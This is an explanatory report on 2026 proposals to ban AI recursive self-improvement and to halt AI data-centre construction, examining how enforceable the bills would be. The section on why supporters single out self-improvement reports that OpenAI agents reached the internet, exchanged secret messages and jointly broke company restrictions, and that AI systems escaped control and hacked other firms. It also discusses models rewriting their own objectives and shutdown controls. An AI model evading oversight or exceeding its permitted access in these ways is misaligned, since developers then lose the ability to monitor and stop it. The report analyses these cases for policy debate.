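# Proposals to ban recursive self-improvement of AI and halt data-centre construction: what they would require and whether they can be enforced

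## Recursive self-improvement, computing power and data centres

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. This research, like almost everything else people do with large AI models, runs on specialised computers in AI data centres. In 2026, members of the US Congress, campaign groups and some officials abroad proposed legal limits on both RSI and data centres. These proposals would forbid AI systems from improving AI systems, or stop the construction of new data centres, usually through a moratorium, which is a legal halt that lasts until a stated date or until a condition is met. Both kinds of proposal aim to keep AI from advancing beyond human control.

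### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The developer's computers set the parameters by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. Further training rewards the model for solving problems, following instructions and using software tools.

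This long computation, the training run, comes late in the job. Researchers first need ideas about what to change, such as the model's structure or the mix of data. Engineers turn the ideas into code, and the team tries them out on small models because a full-sized run can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). But a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Once the large run starts, engineers watch it for faults and restart it when it breaks down. After the run, staff measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities and try to find out whether it behaves as they intended. Senior people then decide whether to release it.

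This work as a whole is called AI research and development (AI R&D). *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a task list by the research group Epoch AI, divides it into more than sixty tasks under six headings: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

AI systems now take part in every stage of AI development, but to different degrees. At the leading companies they write most of the code. They also generate and filter training data and supply the reward signal in the later part of a model's training, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic writes that its Claude models can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It also describes a routine upgrade that began crashing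 tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate with little explanation, and in about two hours the model traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. These are a company's accounts of its own product, but Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude is weaker at judging what to work on. Pistillo and colleagues find that, as of November 2026, people still set the overall direction of research and make the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

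An outsider can check a little of this. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) describes asking a commercial AI system, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. After a single prompt, the system trained a small model. At a second request, it tried a series of improvements, apparently with some success. The result was still poor, which did not surprise Conitzer, because an ordinary user's account comes with very little computing power.

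### The loop, from 1965 to the present

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Such a machine is now called a superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) came later, and Salvaggio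 (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it.

Good's argument begins with a machine that is already better than people at everything, but the present-day version requires only a system that is good at AI R&D. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at research in effect give a company a larger research staff, which then produces better AI systems. The improvements can be in hardware, meaning more and better chips, or in software, meaning data, code and training methods. Software improvements can be used in the research almost at once, while better hardware requires years of manufacturing and building.

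Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Researchers measure this with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of the total takes twice as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research, the automated workforce has meanwhile grown by a factor of 2^r, so the new doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the last if r = 2, the same time if r = 1, and about 1.4 times as long if r = 0.5, in which case progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Those values imply acceleration, though they rest on limited data and on the assumption that nothing else slows progress.

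Other things may well hold back recursive self-improvement. Experiments need computers, long training runs take time, and tasks that AI does badly delay the ones it does well. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, makes this last point in a discussion with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He says a model may write far more code than a person without making the researcher a hundred times as productive, because the work stalls wherever the model has poor judgement or cannot check its own work.

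### Assistance, supervised projects and full autonomy

AI companies define recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently. Some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others reserve the term for AI that does so fully autonomously, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). RSI has existed for years under the broader definition, since programmers have used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Anthropic uses the stricter definition, an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and says it has not reached that point.

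*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a different classification, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It distinguishes "weak" RSI, in which a system gets better within a fixed method and with diminishing returns, from "strong" RSI, in which the system gets better at improving itself. A program that searches for a more efficient network design counts as weak, however little help it needs, because its search method stays the same.

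For legal purposes, the amount of human involvement matters most, and it has roughly three levels. The least automated is assistance, where a person directs the work and reviews all of it, and the AI system speeds up parts.

In a supervised project, the AI system does most of the task from start to finish, while the researcher sets a goal, corrects the system's course and approves the result. OpenAI's automated "research intern" works this way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes it as carrying out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In an Anthropic project from April 2026, agents (models that work through long tasks on their own, using software tools) studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses,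 designed every experiment and shared their findings. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

Full autonomy means that AI builds its successor unaided. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, distinguishes a highly autonomous system, which plans and carries out work within goals that people set, from a fully autonomous one, which also chooses the goals. Pistillo and colleagues use a stricter definition, counting the transfer to AI as complete only when AI agents do the work, review it and authorise the major decisions, with no human in any of those roles.

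A company can hand over some of these roles sooner than others, which makes some cases hard to classify. Conitzer describes a working group that could not agree whether a process still counts as RSI if people only supply more hardware, or only approve each step. Approval may be a weak check. A judge who sees that an opaque program has labelled a defendant "high-risk" will find it hard to go against the label, and a researcher would presumably find it harder to reject an AI system's case for its even more capable successor.

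### Compute and the buildings that supply it

Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI models. People often count it in arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion fragments needs around 6 × 10^24 operations. Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter for every fragment it produces. A single answer therefore takes little compute, but a popular service produces a great many answers. After about 30 trillion fragments of output, this model would have used as much compute in answering as in training.

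Companies divide their compute among several uses. A large training run is a single job in which many thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange results. Companies also run a great many experiments, which are smaller jobs. Serving users means running copies of a finished model, which need to exchange little data with one another and can therefore be spread over many sites. An AI agent that does research also runs as a copy of a finished model, so the same machines can switch between serving customers and doing AI R&D within a day.

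Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same ability with less compute. It seriously complicates attempts to limit AI by limiting hardware. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, its capacity for training such models grows as much as if it had doubled the size of its data centre.

An AI data centre contains racks of servers, each with several accelerators, which are chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. Fast network links connect the accelerators so that thousands can work on one model. Transformers and switchgear bring in electricity, and batteries or generators provide it when the supply fails. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which cooling equipment removes.

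Builders state the size of a data centre in megawatts, the rate at which it can draw electricity, because power and cooling limit how many chips it can run. Floor area is a much poorer guide to that number. If each AI chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, a 100-megawatt site can run about 50,000 of them. Megawatts are still only a rough guide to computing power, because newer chips do more arithmetic with the same electricity. An owner can therefore increase a site's computing power by replacing its chips, without adding megawatts.

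### Two restrictions on one process

AI R&D needs compute and researchers, whether human or artificial. A ban on recursive self-improvement would restrict the use of AI systems as researchers but not the equipment. Companies could still build larger data centres and have human staff train larger models in them.

A construction halt, by contrast, would restrict equipment but let AI systems carry on doing research with the machines already in place. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at AI R&D, with running costs like today's, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. These systems would still need compute for their experiments. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data available suggest that better software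 alone could not produce an intelligence explosion, and a shortage of data centres would then limit progress.

### What "enforceable" means

Any such law must first define the offence clearly enough for a company to tell beforehand whether a project is legal, and for a court to tell afterwards. This is hard for self-improvement because the change is gradual. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* expects recursive self-improvement to arrive through compounding improvements, without a single breakthrough, and finds no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. A new data centre is easier to define, but legislators still have to decide whether to cover extensions, replacement chips and ordinary data centres that switch to AI.

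A ban also requires verification, a way for a regulator or another country to check compliance and detect breaches. Verification has to cover internal use, which is a company's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work. A broad ban would also cover private use, which is use by people outside the company through a paid service, on rented computers or on their own machines. Anthropic considers training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and their ingredients have many innocent uses.

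In the simplest calculation, a penalty deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what the company would gain by cheating. If cheating is worth $10 billion and the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine has to exceed $40 billion. Breaking a ban might give a company a lasting lead in AI, which could be worth more than any fine it is able to pay. Prison terms for executives or the seizure of equipment change the calculation, but their deterrent effect also depends on the chance of detection.

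Finally, the rule must be hard to get around. Under a ban on self-improvement, a company might move the research to another country, or have an employee approve whatever the AI system proposes. People outside the companies could use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's involvement. Under a construction halt, a developer could rent machines abroad or install newer chips in a building it already owns.

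## The case for prohibiting recursive self-improvement

Most people who want to ban recursive self-improvement are trying to prevent superintelligence. Some would ban the process itself, while others would ban superintelligence and treat the ability to automate AI research as a reason to ban a system before it surpasses people at everything else.

### Calls for a moratorium before 2026

In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly, but no leading company paused. The proposed limit was based on how powerful a model was, regardless of whether humans or automated systems did the research.

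Two years later, the Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind that letter, specifically addressed self-improvement in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025). It asked the Trump administration for a moratorium on developing future systems that might escape human control, including systems able to improve or copy themselves. Van Beek argued that such systems "could evolve beyond their original programming" and that a moratorium would give the government time to prepare safeguards. Van Beek, who had spent twenty years advising John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, presented the moratorium as a way to protect the presidency from uncontrolled machines and rival authorities.

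This request for a policy specified no end date, enforcing body or penalty. The institute was more specific about a companion measure, an automatic off-switch for every advanced AI system. The switch would halt a system that behaved dangerously, and only a person could restart the system. The plan the administration published in July 2025 contained no moratorium.

Later that year, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The call did not specify who would decide when scientists had reached consensus. In *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), Sanders cited this call and the 2023 letter in support of a bill on data centres.

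### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The Senate version is S. 5493. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

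The bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy a superintelligent system. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system counts as superintelligent under the bill if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors had started with a wider definition. In early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, along with systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly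 as capable as a person. Because of the word "match", the early definition might have covered a product already on the market.

The bill addresses recursive self-improvement mainly through a further ban on systems that show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's wording. A precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the abilities to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions.

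The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of these characteristics, and it counts a company's internal use as deployment. The ban would thus apply to a model that a company never released, and to the investors who paid for it. It would also apply to a model that could automate AI research but had never done any. Critics object that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

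The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI systems, which the sponsors define as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion fragments of text. The pause would apply even to advanced systems designed entirely by human researchers. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The bill sets no deadline for either condition, so a slow or underfunded department could prolong the pause for years.

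After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built.

Individuals who broke or tried to evade these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing sentences for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which usually means forcibly dissolving the company. According to Reason, the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious risk, so a manager could commit a crime without intending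 to build a forbidden system.

### Khanna's bill and the "skinny bill"

As of 29 September 2026, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was planning to introduce a more direct ban, the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill from a summary that Khanna gave to the broadcaster CNBC. The bill would prohibit models that recursively self-improve. It would also prohibit models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement.

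The ban on recursive self-improvement would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. It could then become legal under supervision, whereas Sanders and Casar would make their ban on superintelligence permanent. The agency would license the training and deployment of models and write standards for testing, kill switches and isolated test environments. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier company and report to the agency. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before they released a model.

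The criminal penalties in the summary apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and to people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. None of these offences directly punishes the research, so someone who ran a self-improving model inside a company with every safeguard switched on might break the licensing rules without committing any of them.

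In November Casar asked for something narrower than his own bill. He posted "Ban RSI" on X, then told *Machine Gods*, an NPR podcast, that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress. The restriction would be an open-ended moratorium, applying "until we have better control on the situation". Reason reports that when asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which suggests that the shorter bill did not yet have its own definition, enforcer or penalty.

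A bill limited to RSI would be easier to defend politically because it would leave out the new department and the general pause. But it would lose some of the provisions that could make a ban work. The sponsors would still have to give an existing agency, or a new one smaller than the department, the job of inspecting companies and deciding which uses of AI in research were illegal.

### The British bill

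In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence because it sees a risk of human extinction. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill targets systems that could seriously damage national security by displacing, evading or disabling the human authorities responsible for it.

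A system could meet this definition without outperforming people at most tasks, because the definition depends on what the system could do to a government. The bill would also limit the precursors to such systems and require them to be monitored. It would create new criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment.

Sobel told Parliament that a superintelligent system would be "an entity in its own right" rather than a tool, able to improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. He compared it to a rogue power inside the country's data centres. Self-improvement is one of several dangers he described, and the British bill is more a ban on uncontrollable systems than on automated research.

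### Why supporters single out self-improvement

Most improvements in AI affect one kind of work at a time. Better X-ray reading, for example, helps hospitals but does not help develop the next model. But a model that gets better at AI research can speed up progress in everything models do, including medicine, weapons design and hacking. Anyone who fears the combined result therefore has a reason to restrict only this activity. Casar told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs".

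Self-improvement also removes the people who might notice that something has gone wrong. In ordinary development, someone can object at any stage, from choosing a goal to releasing the model. As AI systems take over the work, they can produce code and experiments faster than anyone can read them, so the company needs AI reviewers too. A reviewer that is a copy of the system it reviews may well have the same blind spots.

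Under recursive self-improvement, a fault can pass from one generation of models to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model has a 3 per cent chance of acquiring a serious, unnoticed fault that its successors inherit. After 20 generations, the chance that at least one such fault has entered the line is about 46 per cent. Good testing could find a fault later, but a company that releases one generation a year has 20 years to do so, while an automated process might go through 20 generations much sooner.

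Khanna's summary singles out the changes that would be hardest to reverse. If a model can rewrite its own objectives, people may no longer know what those objectives are. If it can also alter its containment and shutdown controls, they may be unable to stop it once they discover the change. Other mistakes in AI development are easier to tolerate because people can switch the system off and try again.

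The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act say that companies are already failing to keep track of their systems. Their main example is an incident at OpenAI that became known in July 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, more than 1,000 of the company's AI agents found a way to reach the internet on their own, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages, and worked together to break the company's restrictions. The sponsors say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the incident.

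This account comes from politicians promoting a bill. They quote three dramatic messages out of tens of thousands, which reveals little about what most of the agents were doing. They do not say that the agents trained or improved a model, so the incident is not an example of recursive self-improvement. It better supports the more modest claim that a leading developer can run a large group of agents and fail for days to notice that they are breaking its rules. That failure would be more serious if the agents were designing the next model.

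The danger of noticing a problem late depends on how fast the research moves. A full-sized training run takes months, so a two-week delay would still leave time to stop the run. Software changes can take effect much sooner. If AI agents altered the code for monitoring or testing, they could affect every later experiment before anyone checked.

The sponsors also say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. Sanders told reporters that if the companies' own leaders say they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make the technology more advanced. This argument rests on the judgement that a company should control its present models before it builds stronger ones, and it does not require a prediction about when superintelligence will arrive. It would justify a general pause at least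 as well as a ban on RSI, which may be why the bill contains both.

### Why they want to act before the process is complete

Recursive self-improvement has not happened yet by Anthropic's strict definition. Supporters of a ban see this as the reason to hurry. Sanders compares the situation to a car racing towards a cliff, where the driver has to brake rather than just ease off the accelerator.

This fear can be stated more exactly using r, the returns to research effort. If r is 1.5, in the middle of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, and AI does all the research, a first doubling of software efficiency that takes 12 months would be followed by three that take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and a fifth that takes 3. A legislature that waited for four doublings before reacting would let more than two and a half years pass. If it then spent a year passing a law, it would be regulating systems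 far more advanced than the ones it had debated.

Taken literally, the same arithmetic implies that with r = 1.5 the intervals shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would fit into less than four years. That cannot happen, and a shortage of compute or some other bottleneck would end the acceleration at some point. If r is below 1, progress slows and there is more time for legislation. The case for early action therefore requires a belief that acceleration is plausible and that Congress would be slower, but not certainty about an explosion.

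Some evidence suggests that partial automation is already speeding up AI progress. In November 2026 the non-profit evaluator Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Reason, METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If so, AI accounted for at least a quarter of the total pace. Casar published his "Ban RSI" post a day after METR released the estimate.

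If AI use accounts for a quarter or a third of the pace of progress, as that estimate implies, human researchers with large computers might still produce much of that progress under a ban. The estimate also covers well-specified tasks, and AI systems are weaker at choosing what to work on. It supports the claim that the loop has begun to matter, but it is not enough to establish whether the loop will keep accelerating.

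Another reason to act early is that a ban on finished superintelligence may be impossible to enforce. The government would need to seize or destroy a system that, by definition, could outperform the officials sent to stop it. Sanders and Casar would have their department supervise such destruction, but the precursor rules are meant to make it unnecessary by letting the authorities intervene while people can still switch the system off.

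This means prohibiting some systems because of what they might lead to. The sponsors say today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is very close to the first precursor on their list. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier companies already have. That reading is consistent with the sponsors' argument. If they are right that the dangerous ability already exists, a ban that exempted every current model would come too late.

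Some employees of AI companies accept the case for stopping. *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes two who endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path.

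Uribe's argument is easier to accept because it works even if a good outcome is fairly likely. A ban postpones the benefits, but people can lift it later, and nobody can undo human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The comparison becomes harder if the delay causes many deaths, for instance by holding back new medicines, or if it lets a more reckless developer achieve recursive self-improvement first. Scholz makes a stronger claim about probability. Uribe and Scholz both work close to the technology, but a few endorsements collected by the bill's sponsors do not show how common these views are among their colleagues.

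### Why they doubt voluntary limits

Sanders's Senate office lists promises by three AI companies to stop if their technology becomes too dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, if they outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI said it would "halt further development", if their systems went beyond what they could operate safely. In September 2026 the sponsors judged that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise.

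Each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met, and a company that continues can always say that its safeguards are still adequate. Outsiders have trouble proving otherwise because they cannot see the internal models and tests. The sponsors' accusation depends on their view that the dangerous point has already arrived, which the companies could dispute, but their objection to companies making that judgement themselves applies either way. Casar told Roll Call that letting firms set limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

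Competition gives a company a reason to continue even if it sincerely wants to slow down. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, collects statements by industry leaders who would like to slow down. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, strongly supported an attempt to slow down if other countries did the same.

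Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each value a joint slowdown at 3 points and a race between them at 2. A company that races while its rival slows down gets 4, and the rival gets 1. Whatever the other company does, racing brings one point more. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 by slowing down together. A legal penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice, provided that the companies expected to be caught if they raced.

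This argument serves supporters of a ban better than accusing executives of bad faith, because it applies even to executives who mean what they say. It also sets a demanding standard for the law, because Hassabis and Amodei both made their support depend on what other countries do, and an American statute cannot bind those countries. Sanders, Casar and Khanna therefore want the United States to seek international agreements as well.

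The sponsors are trying to avoid a law that companies could choose to ignore. On the day that Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a weaker one, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish guidelines on how organisations can safely deploy AI agents. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, notes that the guidelines would be voluntary. They might help a careful company but would not stop one that preferred to take the risk.

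### Prospects

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has almost no chance of becoming law in the Congress that received it. ABC News said in September that it was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled both chambers and lawmakers had struggled to agree even on much milder AI rules. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress meets in January 2027. Khanna will also have to introduce his proposal in the new Congress if he wants a vote on it there.

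The larger obstacle is President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he described superintelligence as a race the United States must win. If he vetoed a ban, supporters would need two-thirds of both the House and the Senate to override him. Neither party is likely to hold that many seats, so an override would need many Republican votes.

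Casar thinks a pared-down bill might win some of them. There are signs of interest in both parties. In September Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. But agreeing on a criminal law would be much harder than attending the same conference, and not everyone who worries about superintelligence supports this one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

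Progressive Democrats also want the party's potential presidential candidates to take up the ban for 2028, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). Two likely contenders had already put forward milder measures. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. A federal ban on RSI before 2029 is therefore unlikely, though a short bill with a clear definition would have a better chance than one that also creates a government department.

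Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning an individual MP introduced it without the government's backing. Such bills get little parliamentary time and, as Out-Law points out, very rarely become law. ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries to introduce similar bans.

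## The case for halting data-centre construction

Five months before he announced his proposed ban on superintelligence, Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. His Senate office called it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". Many people who want the same halt are more worried about electricity bills, water and noise than about AI itself. People with either concern can support the bill, but they would want the halt to end at different times.

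### The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026, and it has no cosponsors. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the same bill in the House as H.R. 9442 on 24 June. *US HB9442* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan, lists 14 House cosponsors, all Democrats. Both versions went to committee, and LegiScan records no further action on either.

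The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers two overlapping groups of facilities. The first is sites that develop or run AI models "at scale". The bill does not define "at scale" or set a minimum size for these sites. The second is sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or server racks that each receive at least 20 kilowatts. At 2 kilowatts per AI chip, a 20-megawatt site can run about 10,000 chips.

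The 20-megawatt test depends on equipment, so an inspector could apply it without knowing what the computers were doing. It would also cover some facilities that have little to do with AI, such as a liquid-cooled cryptocurrency mine. The bill counts adjoining plots under common control as one site, so a developer could not avoid the test by dividing a campus into 19-megawatt buildings owned by different subsidiaries. A developer might still try building them several miles apart.

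From the day the bill became law, the construction or upgrading of these data centres could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites. The bill has no exemption for projects that already have permits, sites with their own power plants or government computers. Existing data centres could keep running, but their owners probably could not replace old chips with faster ones, because the definition of a data centre includes its equipment. However, the bill does not define "upgrading" or specify whether a company may replace a chip that fails.

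To end the halt, Congress would have to pass one or more laws requiring the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure among other things that they do not threaten "the future of humanity". The legislation would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the wealth of AI companies with the public. New data centres would not be allowed to raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They would have to create union jobs without a government subsidy, and affected communities could reject them.

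Even if Congress did all this, the bill sets no end date, and the halt would continue until a law expressly ended it. Since most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, 41 senators could keep the moratorium in force for years. But one Congress cannot bind the next, and a later one with enough votes could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

During the halt, the Secretary of Energy would publish a report every three months on each AI data centre, including its water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and land deals. The Secretary could demand documents, inspect sites and refuse future permits to companies that broke the rules. The bill does not set a fine or prison sentence for illegal construction. It also does not require the reports to state how many chips a site contains or which models a company trains there. Neighbours would learn a lot from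 the reports, but a regulator tracking AI development would have to estimate computing power from electricity use.

The last part of the bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage to AI data centres in any country, including allies, without laws comparable to those that would end the American halt. Few countries, if any, have laws that both require government approval of AI products and share the industry's wealth with workers, so the ban would at first exclude nearly every foreign buyer. Without the ban, chips that American companies could no longer install at home might go to data centres abroad.

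### Other calls for a national halt

Campaigners had asked for a halt before Sanders wrote his bill. In December 2025, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), a coalition's letter to Congress, called for a moratorium on approving and building new data centres. The letter is broader than the bill because it covers data centres in general, and it blames cryptocurrency as well as AI for their rapid growth.

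Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the most senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a national moratorium on the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced her bill. He wants it to last until data centres no longer harm "our nation's air, water, and power bills", according to *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (Office of Rep. Frank Pallone, 2026). A month later he sounded slightly more conciliatory. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) describes the moratorium as a threat he would use to obtain strict rules. The House bill went to his committee, which he is in line to chair when Democrats take over the House in January 2027.

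In November Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium (Merino, 2026, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*). He included it in a list of things he wanted Senate Republicans to do in the six weeks before they lost their majority, along with suspending the petrol tax and funding rural hospitals. The halt would last until Congress passed a "bill of rights" guaranteeing that rates would not rise, according to a spokesperson's statement reproduced in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*.

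Hawley's call gives a halt to construction support from both parties, but that support does not extend to the Sanders bill. His call contains nothing about approving AI products or sharing wealth. Hawley also worries about AI itself. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) notes that he opened an investigation into OpenAI after the July incident and asked experts at a hearing who is liable "when AI goes rogue". But he chose a condition that Congress could meet without passing any law on AI safety.

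On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) names Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, Chellie Pingree of Maine and two newly elected members, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan. The group proposed no new terms, but some of its members will have more power in the next Congress. McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which decides how most bills reach a House vote, and Pingree is likely to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department.

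A more radical proposal, the Limits to AI Act, comes from the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, which opposes continual economic growth. In Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), Kirsten Stade presents it as a way to put "meaningful bounds" on AI's threats to people and nature, citing both the risk of losing control of AI and the energy it consumes. The largest data centre in 2010 could draw 0.1 gigawatts, and the chip company Nvidia has announced plans for a data centre 100 times larger. A moratorium could allow a site of that size once Congress had passed the required laws, so someone who objects to the energy use itself would want a limit that stayed in place afterwards.

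### The local case

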